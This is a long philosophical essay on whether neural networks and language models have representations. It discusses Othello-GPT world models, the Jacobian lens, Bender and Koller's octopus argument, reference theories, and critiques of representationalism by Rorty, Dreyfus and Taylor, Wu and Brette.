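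Othello-GPT does well on all four criteria, since a linear probe can read the board from its activations and the model handles openings that weren't in its training data. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to one task, because having a map of Toronto should help to explain every trip you make in the city.

Because the four conditions don't require that error be possible, they leave the disjunction problem unsolved. A state could meet all of them with either "horse" or "horse or cow at night" as its content. Yetman deliberately leaves open how the content of a language model's states is determined, so the account implies that Othello-GPT represents something without specifying exactly what.

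Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask a narrower question. They want to know when a network's activations contain a simplified model of the world that its data came from. Suppose w is a state of the world, such as a game in progress. A process α turns it into the network's input, here a list of moves, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

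g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In other words, reading the board from the activations with g gives the same result as reading it from the game with φ, though in practice the results only have to match approximately. Both functions must be simple, because otherwise g could calculate almost anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg only require a world model to register the world's current state, whereas Richens and colleagues require it to predict the effects of actions.

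They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

| Condition | What it requires | The Othello board |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the model straight from the input | Met for the discs' owners, but not for whether a square is empty |
| Emergent | No simple function gets the model from the output | Apparently met, since different boards can allow the same moves |
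| Causal | The model helps to determine some aspect of the output | Met, because changing a disc changes the moves |
| Causally complete | The model determines the whole output | Doubtful, because the network seems to use shortcuts as well |

Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers have probed its internal states for which squares are empty and who owns each disc. A linear function of the moves can tell whether anyone has played on a square, so a probe that finds the empty squares tells us little about what the network has learned. Working out who owns a disc is harder because it requires following all the captures.

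### Planets without gravity

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look inside a network, while Vafa and colleagues study how it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues reason that a scientist who understands a subject can draw the right conclusions from very little data. They argue that a network with a certain model of the world should similarly tend to learn new tasks in terms of that model, and they call this tendency its *inductive bias*.

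The paper's main example is a network with 109 million weights, trained to predict the positions of planets. Its training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems in which the planets moved according to Newton's laws. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues also used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's forces in five groups of solar systems. It found a different formula for each group, and none of them was Newton's. One was

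F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well, and the program recovered Newton's law from it every time.

The comparison may be a little unfair. A planet that is much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions alone give the network little information about mass, which the comparison model received directly. But this doesn't obviously explain why the distance disappeared, because the network could easily have computed the distance from the positions.

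As Vafa and colleagues note, Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from their shapes before Newton explained them. The network could have learned something closer to Kepler's rules, and its activations might then represent features of the orbits without representing forces. The result therefore counts against a particular world model, not against representation in general.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned Othello. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each possible board, retrained each network on a few examples, and looked at its answers for other games. If the network learns in terms of boards, two games that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. They scored both tendencies, with 1 as perfect. For a transformer, the type of network that Li and colleagues used, learning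 Othello left the first score almost unchanged (0.708 before and 0.703 after) and lowered the second from 0.843 to 0.624. For four other types of network, the first score rose but the second fell.

The networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that its states might represent something closer to "a board with these legal moves" than to one particular board.

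These results are compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network can use an internal board to find legal moves and still fail to use it when it learns a new task. Retraining also changes the weights, so it tests what the network tends to learn as well as what its activations already contain. But we should be more careful in saying that a network "has a model of Othello". The interventions support that claim for finding legal moves, whereas Yetman's map of Toronto is supposed to help with any trip in the city.

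### Words that a model is ready to say

In Othello, researchers can compare a network's activations with the board. They have no such reference for most of what a large language model does. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a way to identify some of a language model's internal states by the words those states make it more likely to produce (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

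The idea comes from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience. Many brain processes run separately, and according to the theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, contrasts the circuits that adjust your posture, which you aren't aware of, with a plan to go shopping, which you can describe and think through. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in Claude models. They take no position on whether such models have experiences.

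Suppose you slightly change the activations in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely and others less likely, either immediately or later in the text. In a single text, the effect depends on the context, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts. For layer ℓ, this gives a table of numbers

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

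where h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations in layer ℓ at word t, and h(final, t′) for those in the last layer at the same word or a later one. They multiply an activation by J, and then by the table W that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for words. Apart from a step that rescales the numbers, the scores are WJh. The words with the highest scores are the ones that the activation tends to make the model say. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

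Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't need labelled examples. It also has an advantage over autoencoder features, which researchers have to name by guessing from the inputs that activate them. The lens gives each direction a word based on that direction's effects on the output.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

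This is less impressive than it sounds, because the lens selects directions for their effects on the model's output. So Gurnee and colleagues divided the pattern of activations for a concept into a part made up of at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They gave the two parts equal strength and used each to replace one concept with another. The lens part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder had no effect when they stopped it from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

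A probe might well find the concept in the remainder too, so the result is useful evidence that information can be present without being available for verbal report. But the test measures success by the model's output, which favours directions chosen for their relation to that output. Tests in which the model is producing text about something else are more informative.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven". None of this appeared in the model's output. When they told the model to ignore a concept, the concept sometimes still appeared in the lens, but less often than when they told the model to think about it. According to their summary of other experiments, a model with these states suppressed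 could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

A model can represent a concept that doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked which part of speech should come next, "adjective" did appear. They conclude that the model represents and uses the property in both cases, and that the question affects only whether its name becomes available. The lens also works only for concepts whose names are single items in the model's vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to extend it to longer words and phrases.

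The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and that his team's paper changed partly in response to their queries. This scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

The sport and the sum differ under Harding's criteria. The state that leads to "Soccer" carries information about the coming answer, and the model uses it. But any sport would have been an acceptable answer, so it's hard to say what a mistaken choice would be. The state that the lens reads as "seven" can be wrong, because 3² − 2 has only one answer.

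## Are a language model's states about the world or about text?

A state that makes a language model likely to produce the word "Paris" might be about the city or the word, or it might be a forecast of which words will come next. One reason to think the state can only be about text is that the model has never been to Paris and most of what shaped the state was text.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

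Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known argument for this conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

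The octopus handles small talk well. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

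By "meaning", they mean a relation between an expression and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to get across. Their argument is roughly:

1. A model that learns only from text receives expressions, but never the things outside language that they go with.
2. The patterns among expressions don't reveal what those things are.
3. So the model can't learn what the expressions mean, however much text it receives.

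A current chatbot would give the islander sensible advice about the bear, but Bender and Koller could still deny that it understands her. They considered a similar case: programs that learn to translate from unmatched collections of text in two languages. They wrote that if these programs ever became as accurate as those that learn from matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might only mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply would work for almost any success, so we have to look at the argument's steps.

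Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the Java programs on a code-sharing website couldn't run one, because the code doesn't show what happens when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that the website also contains tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Bender and Koller answer that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. But the tests are text too, and learning what programs do would help a model predict them. Ordinary prose contains similar clues, since train times, street directions and weather reports all depend partly on where Paris is.

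Researchers disagree about the conclusion too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Models that take images and use tools

Bender and Koller limit their argument to models that learn only from text. They accept that photographs, or records of people interacting, could supply some of what is missing. Most leading models now take images too, and many use tools, for example to search the web or run code they have written. Step 1 is therefore false of these models as a whole.

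Much of what language models have learned still came mostly from text. Most facts about Paris probably reached them that way, and tools often return text as well. Suppose a model asks a weather service for the temperature in Paris and gets "14°C". The reply is also text, but it depends on the current air temperature there, not on what anyone has written about the city. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment never received a reading like this.

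In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. Inside the network, a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" are both lists of numbers. Learning to associate the two lists connects one internal state with another, but doesn't explain why either is about anything outside the network.

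### "Paris" from the first layer to the last

A language model forms a series of states for the word "Paris". As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, a model begins by giving each word a fixed list of numbers. The list for "Paris" is the same after "Helen ran away with" as after "The Seine flows through". Each layer then adds information from earlier words, so later states can distinguish the Trojan prince from the city. The model uses the last state to calculate probabilities for the next word.

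So the first state is plausibly about the word, and the last seems to be a forecast. The dispute is mainly about the states in between. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study in which Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and countries from language models' internal states. Their predictions were better than chance for every model, and more accurate for larger models. But states that carry information about where Paris is can also carry information about its name and the words likely to follow. We need a theory of content to decide which of these the states represent.

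### Luke's text message

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply content externalism to the problem. Their example is Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the description he has in mind fits Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

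The word "Paris" in a model's training text also has a history that goes back, through many writers, to the city. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that the model receives more than patterns of symbols. If the model belongs to our linguistic community, its word "Paris" refers to the city, even if it knows as little about Paris as Luke knows about Peano.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since young children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a language model could have even an undemanding intention like this.

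Even if they are right, their conclusion is about the words a model produces. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that inherited history explains how these words connect with earlier human uses but leaves something underdescribed. That explanation leaves out what happens inside the model. When a photocopier copies a page about Paris, the word on the copy refers to the city, but no state of the photocopier does. Any conclusion about a model's activations has to be based on what those activations do.

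### What training selected the state for

Coelho Mollo and Millière start with internal states. They hold that a state is about something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying it. This view is close to teleosemantics.

Information about Paris reaches a language model indirectly. The city affects people, they write about it, and training on what they write changes the model's weights. The function of the resulting internal state is harder to identify. In the first stage of training, a model improves only by predicting text, and "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" points out that nothing at this stage directly rewards truth. This seems to favour the view that the state represents a prediction about text rather than a fact about Paris.

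But a state can have a narrower function than the whole model, just as a heart's function is to pump blood, not just to help the animal survive. Training might have strengthened a state because it helped with prediction by keeping track of where Paris is. This doesn't settle whether the state is about the city or the word "Paris", because the same causal chain runs through both, just as the frog's signal depends on small dark things as well as on food.

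Many models are then trained on ratings of their answers by people or other models. A rater marks down "Paris is in Italy" because of where Paris is, not because people rarely write the sentence. This training gives a model's internal state a better claim to having a function that concerns the city. This fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that models trained on human feedback are particularly well placed to have states about the world.

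### Paris as the capital of France

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning has to involve reference. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such accordions exist. We also understand "postage stamp" without having a particular kind of object in mind, since a stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see. Roughly, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. According to *conceptual role theory*, a concept gets most of its meaning from connections like these.

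On this view, the content of the "Paris" state comes from its connections with the states for France, capital cities, the Seine and so on. Piantadosi and Hill say we can discover this content only by studying how internal states relate to one another, not from the training data or the training objective. They think a model can learn such connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as we can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements.

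A model trained on Twin Earth text about the Paris there could be identical to ours. If a state's content depended only on its role among internal states, that model's "Paris" state would have the same content as ours, but an externalist would say it is about a different city. Piantadosi and Hill can partly accommodate this because they treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. Coelho Mollo and Millière think something must connect at least some of the states to the world. Otherwise, nothing explains why one coherent network of connections is right for our world and not another. This argument is close to Newman's objection.

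Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) doubt that the theory applies to language models in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They say that the patterns of inference it describes involve prelinguistic representations of outside things, and that language models lack these representations.

### Which answers can be true together?

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the main positions by whether they accept *inferential* meaning, which comes from relations among words, and whether they also accept reference. The last row is Søgaard's own position.

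| Position | Example | What it implies about "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| No meaning | Bender and Koller | Patterns of words only |
| Inferential meaning only | Piantadosi and Hill | A role: France's capital, on the Seine |
| Reference through matching structure | Pavlick | The city, because the model's states mirror relations among places |
| Reference through earlier speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen | The city, because the word's history goes back to it |
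| Reference for chatbots only | Coelho Mollo and Millière | The city, after training on human feedback |
| Reference through both structure and earlier speakers | Søgaard | The city, mainly through the history of its name |

These positions are more compatible than the table suggests. Piantadosi and Hill don't deny that reference plays some part in meaning, so we could combine their account of internal states with Mandelkern and Linzen's account of output words. The internal state for "Paris" would then get its meaning from its role, and the output word would refer to the city. Søgaard's own combination allows for differences between words, because structure may be enough to pick out colours, whereas a proper name like "Paris" depends more on who has used it.

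The two positions conflict over a model that has had no human feedback. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument would apply to it, but on the "chatbots only" position it cannot refer to anything. Søgaard objects to that position by imagining a model already so good at conversation that the feedback stage changes none of its weights. The models before and after this stage are identical, yet on the "chatbots only" position only the second could refer to Paris. If people then copied both, there would be many identical models, only some of which could refer.

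Søgaard finds this absurd. But a teleosemanticist already accepts something similar, that three networks with the same weights could have states with different contents if their training differed. It's also unclear whether Coelho Mollo and Millière hold the position in the table. They say that models trained only on text may have states about the world, and mention human feedback as the strongest case.

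Søgaard also thinks that a history of human use behind a model's words is not enough for the model to understand them. A model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would have the same history behind its words as a much better model. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, because they ask whether the words refer, not whether the model understands them.

### A mistake that many people repeat

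The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Suppose most websites gave the year as 1900 and a model repeated this date. The state behind its answer is false if it is about the tower, but accurate if it is a forecast of what people write.

The model's error doesn't show that its states are only about text. Luke's message was false because it was about Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen would treat the model's sentence the same way. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, whether the state misrepresents the date depends on training. If training rewarded only prediction, it rewarded "1900", just as the careless assistant's labels rewarded a network for classifying cows at night as horses. If raters later penalised wrong dates, the state is failing at something it is supposed to do.

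This case is harder for conceptual role theory. The connection between the tower and 1900 is now part of the state's role, so we need a way to distinguish connections that give the state its meaning from those that are simply false beliefs. Reference would help, because we could then say the belief is false of the tower.

We can also test how the model uses the date. If it has only learned a popular phrase, it might produce "1900" after "The Eiffel Tower opened in" but not when it calculates the tower's age. If it has a false state about the tower, we would expect it to get the age wrong too, and to answer that nobody climbed the tower in 1895. Researchers could change the state and see whether all these answers changed together. Another model might predict "1900" when completing text from a tourist website but use 1889 in its own calculations. It would then seem to have one accurate state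 about the tower and another about what people write.

Someone could still argue that a state with all these uses is about the tower *as texts describe it*. That interpretation would make the state accurate again, just as "horse or cow at night" made every response to a cow at night correct. So the tests can provide evidence against interpreting the state as a narrow forecast, but they can't rule out every content that involves text.

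### Reading beliefs from activations

A model that produces "1900" might believe the date, expect other people to give it, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to tell such states apart. To do this, they need to identify a whole *proposition*, a claim that can be true or false, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to identify how the system represents the proposition, because it might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

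Philosophers call states such as believing that something is true, or wanting it to be, *propositional attitudes*. Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records another system's most relevant attitudes over time. An entry might say that the system gives a 90% probability that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1900. A language model's activations would contain its currently active attitudes, and its weights would contain the inactive ones, like your belief that Paris is in France while you are asleep.

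Chalmers tries to avoid the question of whether a system has a mind. He allows *generalised* attitudes, such as models and goals, which needn't be mental. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

The project descends from what Donald Davidson called *radical interpretation*. In David Lewis's version, we know all the facts about Karl as a physical system, and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter has only the facts about behaviour. We saw with the bubble that Karl's choices may not determine whether he is thinking about distant stars, so we have good reason to look inside a network as well as at its behaviour.

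But a network's activations don't show what they represent. Chalmers defines representations as internal things that stand for other things in the world, and Paris is one of his examples of what a pattern of activity might represent. The proposal therefore assumes that a network's states have contents for the log to record and that we can find out what they are. Someone still has to decide whether an entry should mention the city or the word "Paris". The network's weights and activations are enough to decide this if content depends only on role. If content depends on history, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think, the log would also need facts about the network's training.

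### Learning through text and seeing by light

The octopus argument resembles the argument about seeing a star that may have burnt out. We see the star by means of its light, but it doesn't follow that we see only the light. Similarly, a model may get all its information about Paris from text, but this doesn't by itself show that its states represent text rather than Paris.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant called a *sensorigraph*, which records everything a person senses and does. Suppose a network learns from millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. It would have far more information about how Paris looks and sounds than a text model has. But like the text model, it would learn only from data that other people produced through their contact with the city. If learning indirectly in this way meant that the text model's states were only about text, it would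 also mean that this network's states were only about recordings.

Mandelkern and Linzen tell a similar story about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen for text messages. If he learned to use the screen normally, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy is a better candidate for reference than a language model in one way, because he has wishes of his own, such as the wish to get out.

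Language models differ from perceptual systems in what they are for. Eyes evolved because they helped animals find food and avoid danger, not because they helped them predict light. The first stage of a language model's training, however, rewards predicting text. A model's states are therefore more plausibly about text than ours are about light. The network that learns from the sensorigraph is like the language model in this respect, since its training rewards predicting recordings.

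Text also differs from light because it already has content. Light from the Eiffel Tower can mislead you about its shape, but it can't contain the false claim that the tower opened in 1900. A model can inherit that mistake from people who wrote it down. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's words can also refer to the tower because those people's words do, and light couldn't provide that kind of reference.

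Perceivers can also usually check what they see by moving closer or touching it. Bender and Koller mention Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television but didn't learn German from it, as evidence that people learn language through interaction. This is evidence about children, but language models have learned to produce good German without such interaction. Still, a model learning from a fixed collection of text can't ask anyone about the Eiffel Tower or go and look. A model that searches the web or uses a camera can check some things, and training that rewards it for getting them right could give its states functions that concern more than text.

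The argument from perception is about what we are aware of, whereas the octopus argument is about content. A model whose states represented only text wouldn't necessarily be aware of text. Søgaard comes close to confusing the two questions by distinguishing *strong* reference, to the world itself, from *weak* reference, to some representation of the world, and saying that we generally lack direct access to the world. This last claim is indirect realism, and it suggests that human speakers, too, could achieve only weak reference to Paris.

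## Why do representationalist assumptions return in theories that reject them?

The *representationalist assumption* is that a system deals with the world through internal states that stand for parts of it. When theories try to avoid this assumption, it tends to return, either in the theory itself or in what critics find there. Van Gelder offered Watt's governor as a device that works without representations, but Bechtel found a representation in the angle of its arms. Hutto and Myin deny that basic minds have content, though they still need content for people who use language.

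Representationalist assumptions might return because they are true, because they help us describe minds and trained networks, or only because we are used to them. The answer could differ for the three claims called "representationalism": (a) that internal states have content, (b) that their content explains behaviour, and (c) that we are aware of representations rather than things.

### The mind as a mirror

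Richard Rorty blamed the image of the mind as a great mirror containing more or less accurate representations of the world. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he argued that philosophers inherited this image from the seventeenth century. If you think of the mind this way, knowledge looks like accurate reflection, and you will want a discipline to inspect and polish the mirror.

In Rorty's history, Descartes put sensations and thoughts together in a single inner space that the mind could survey with certainty. Locke then confused explaining how a belief arises with justifying it. Suppose you believe there is a cup on the table. Light from the cup helps explain your belief, but to justify it, you give another claim, such as "I put it there a minute ago", which others can accept or dispute. Kant added to the confusion by treating a judgement about an object as a combination of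 representations inside the mind. Philosophers then had their own subject, inner representations, and the job of deciding which ones were accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* explains that Rorty used the work of W. V. Quine and Wilfrid Sellars to challenge the idea of knowledge as accurate representation. Quine had attacked the division between what the mind contributes to knowledge and what experience contributes, and Sellars had denied that a bare sensation can justify a belief. Rorty concluded that we justify a belief by defending it to other people, not by comparing it with the world. In *Wittgenstein, Heidegger, Dewey*, he says that these three earlier philosophers also wanted to stop treating knowledge as accurate representation.

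Martin Heidegger's counter-example, from *Being and Time* (1927), is a carpenter with a hammer. While the work goes well, the carpenter treats the hammer as something for driving nails and hardly notices it. Heidegger calls the hammer in this state *ready-to-hand*. The carpenter doesn't first observe an object with a certain weight and shape and then work out how to use it. He starts to think about the hammer as an object with properties only when it breaks or turns out to be too heavy. Heidegger thought that observing things in this detached way depends on already knowing how to deal with them.

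The example works well against (c), because the carpenter doesn't seem to be aware of an inner hammer, or even to pay much attention to the outer one. It is much weaker against (a), because the carpenter's brain may keep track of where the nail is without the carpenter noticing, as Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching would suggest. The carpenter may also need to order wood for next week, which the hammer doesn't help with.

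### Did Rorty keep the boundary he rejected?

Hubert Dreyfus and Charles Taylor developed Heidegger's point in their book *Retrieving Realism* (2015). They call their target the *mediational picture*. According to Piercey (2016), in a review also titled *Retrieving Realism*, it has four parts:

- We know the world only through something in us, such as images in the mind or sentences we hold true.
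- In principle, we could make a complete inventory of these things.
- Justification has to stop with them, because we can't get behind them.
- They belong to an inner realm that stands opposed to an outer one.

Dreyfus and Taylor think that even philosophers who believe they have escaped Descartes, such as Rorty and Donald Davidson, keep his boundary between mind and world. Davidson held that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. The cup causes you to believe that there is a cup, but it isn't your reason for believing it. To Dreyfus and Taylor, this looks like the same boundary with sentences in place of images.

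Dreyfus and Taylor prefer to start from skills. If you ask a child whether a picture on the wall is crooked, the child looks and tells you. This is a valid comparison of a claim with reality, but the child can make it only by knowing how to stand, where to look and how to keep upright. Dreyfus and Taylor list eleven such elements. They still allow for representation, but think it depends on a more basic way of coping with things.

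Rorty has a good answer to the charge. Roth points out, in another review titled *Retrieving Realism*, that neither Rorty nor Davidson believes that mental representations are central to knowledge. Davidson even thought that giving up the division between our concepts and the raw material they organise would put us back in direct touch with familiar objects. His claim about what can count as a reason doesn't conflict with this, because it doesn't imply that you are aware of your beliefs instead of the cup. Dreyfus and Taylor seem to have read (c) into a theory committed, at most, to (a).

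In a 1980 debate with Dreyfus and Taylor, which Roth quotes at length, Rorty said that we should stop asking which vocabulary matches nature and ask which one suits our purpose. The idea that nature has a vocabulary of its own made some sense when people thought of nature as a book that God had written, but he thought it made none once they had stopped. (If he is right, this also counts against Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others and so easier to refer to.)

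Dreyfus and Taylor want to keep the idea that our descriptions can get reality right, though they allow that more than one description may be correct. For example, chemists tell us that gold has the atomic number 79, while the ancient Egyptians may have found other properties of gold through their religion. But Dreyfus and Taylor also admit that Rorty is right if we can describe only how the world affects creatures like us, and "can't break out". Breaking out requires an inside and an outside, so the boundary they complain of seems to have returned in their own book. This is some evidence that Rorty was right about how hard the picture is to give up.

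Explaining (c) as the effect of a picture doesn't refute it, since a belief can have a bad history and still be true. We can assess the premises of the argument from hallucination without knowing who first compared the mind to a mirror. Dreyfus and Taylor do challenge one premise, that a brain in a vat could have experiences like yours. They say we assume this only because we have already put experience on the inner side of the boundary. But people have vivid experiences in dreams, with their eyes shut, so the assumption doesn't come only from a metaphor. The history is doubtful too, if Caston is right that the veil of perception is an ancient idea.

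Tartaglia, in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, adds that Rorty's conclusion undermines his own strategy. Rorty ends by denying that there is objective truth, because we can always redescribe the world. If so, his history of the idea that the mind mirrors the world is also only one description among many, and it's hard to see how it could show that Descartes and Locke were wrong.

At best, then, the inherited picture shows that habit helps (c) persist. It explains much less about (a) and (b). Neuroscientists say that a place cell represents part of a maze mostly because of what the cell does when the rat gets there.

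### How did anything first come to represent?

Presumably, nothing on Earth represented anything before there was life. In the preprint *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a physical system could first come to have representations, and argues that the main theories can't answer because, when applied to this question, they rely on concepts that fit only systems that already represent.

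By "representation", Wu means something fairly demanding. The state must stand for something, the system's use of it must be sensitive to what it stands for, and it must be capable of error by a standard that belongs to the system and not just to an observer. Wu contrasts this with a *statistical encoding*, a state that compresses patterns in data, as a network's activations do. Such a state might not meet the three conditions, however complex it is.

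Fodor's puzzle about learning concepts is the clearest case of the problem. Suppose a child learns what a horse is by guessing that a certain word applies to horses, then testing the guess. The child must already be able to think about horses to make that guess, so testing guesses can't explain how anybody first came to think about them.

Wu finds a similar circle in teleosemantics:

1. Natural selection doesn't involve representation, so a theory can appeal to it without assuming any.
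2. But selection alone isn't enough. A state has content only if some other part of the system uses it to guide behaviour in the right way.
3. So teleosemantics applies only to systems that are already organised to use their states as guides.
4. How a system first came to be organised like that is what we wanted to explain.

Step 3 is true, but "use" can mean two things. Suppose a small sea animal has a cell that fires when the light dims, and a mutation connects that cell to a muscle. The animal now twitches away whenever a shadow passes over it. This sometimes saves it from a fish, so the connection spreads through its descendants. When the mutation first occurred, the muscle "used" the signal only in the sense that the signal made it contract. We can describe that in terms of cells and light, without mentioning content. Selection then gave the connection a function, and on Millikan's theory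 the signal came to mean something like "danger here".

Wu could ask why we should say the signal represents danger when it might just cause a twitch. This is a serious doubt about whether this kind of use is enough for content, and it is close to Ramsey's question about job descriptions. But it doesn't show that teleosemanticists assume content at the start. They would do so only if they described the muscle as treating the signal *as a sign of* danger.

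Wu's third condition makes the gap look wider. The animal that twitches when a cloud passes never finds out that there was no fish, so it may fail Wu's test. But Millikan doesn't require animals to detect their own mistakes.

Wu's argument about enactivism is more cautious, since Wu doesn't dispute that basic minds might work without content. But if thinking about absent or merely possible things requires content, enactivists have to explain how creatures that lacked content came to have it. Wu takes Hutto and Myin's phrase "the hard problem of content" as an admission that they can't explain this.

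This seems to get the phrase partly wrong. Hutto and Myin used it mainly as a challenge to people who attribute content to basic minds, though they face a version of the problem themselves. But admitting that something is hard to explain doesn't mean assuming it. Wu's method is to identify the step at which a theory relies on a concept that presupposes representation, but Wu doesn't identify such a step here.

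### Could representation have emerged gradually?

A natural reply to Wu is that there was no first representation, just as there was no first tall person. Suppose the sea animal's descendants have a signal that lasts a few seconds after the shadow has passed. In later generations, the signal also stops the animal from feeding. Eventually a second cell, which detects movement in the water, can cancel the signal when there is no fish. We can describe each change without mentioning content, but by the end the animal has a state that outlasts its cause, guides more than one kind of behaviour, and can be corrected.

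Wu anticipates such replies, and answers that explanations using words like "emergence" and "proto-content" tend to presuppose what they are supposed to explain. Someone who describes increasingly organised mechanisms still has to say why their states count as representations rather than physical states with certain causes and effects.

Wu is right that gradualness alone isn't an explanation. We need a theory of content to identify what the animal is gradually acquiring. But needing such a theory doesn't show that all our present concepts are circular. Wu compares this circularity to explaining the first replicating molecule by genetic replication. Biologists who study the origin of replication avoid that mistake by looking for simpler chemistry that could do part of what genes do. The history of the sea animal is an attempt to do the same for representation.

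Trained networks offer another example, which researchers can watch from the beginning. Othello-GPT began with random weights, and after many small changes it had the internal board that researchers could read and alter. Nobody had to assume that it represented the board at the start. Wu would probably call the result a statistical encoding. Wu's case for treating language models this way relies on studies from 2023 and 2024, in which models made mistakes when a problem's usual wording no longer matched its logical structure. Wu says the main argument doesn't depend on those studies.

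Wu's argument leaves open whether (a) is true, but it identifies a habit that can make (a) look inescapable. We easily describe a cell as "telling" a muscle something, and a theory that begins with that description already assumes the content it was meant to explain.

### What the experimenter can see and the animal can't

An experimenter shows a cat bars at different angles and records from a cell in its visual cortex. The cell fires fastest when the bar is vertical, so the experimenter says the cell encodes the bar's angle. The neuroscientist Romain Brette questioned this way of speaking in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018). *Neural coding* (2019) is his reply to the article's many commentators.

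The experimenter knows both the angle of the bar and the firing of the cell, and can compare them. The cat has only the activity of its own brain, with no independent knowledge of the bar to compare it with. For Brette, the "code" is therefore a fact about the experimenter's situation. If we say that the cat's brain decodes it, we credit the cat with knowledge that only the experimenter has.

The cells that set the heartbeat, for example, fire faster as you run faster. A scientist could estimate your speed from them, but few people would say that your heart encodes your speed. Brette also mentions sensory cells that fire less and less when a stimulus stays the same. Some scientists say that this lets the cells transmit more information. But the same firing rate now goes with a different stimulus, so the extra information is available only to somebody who knows how the code has changed.

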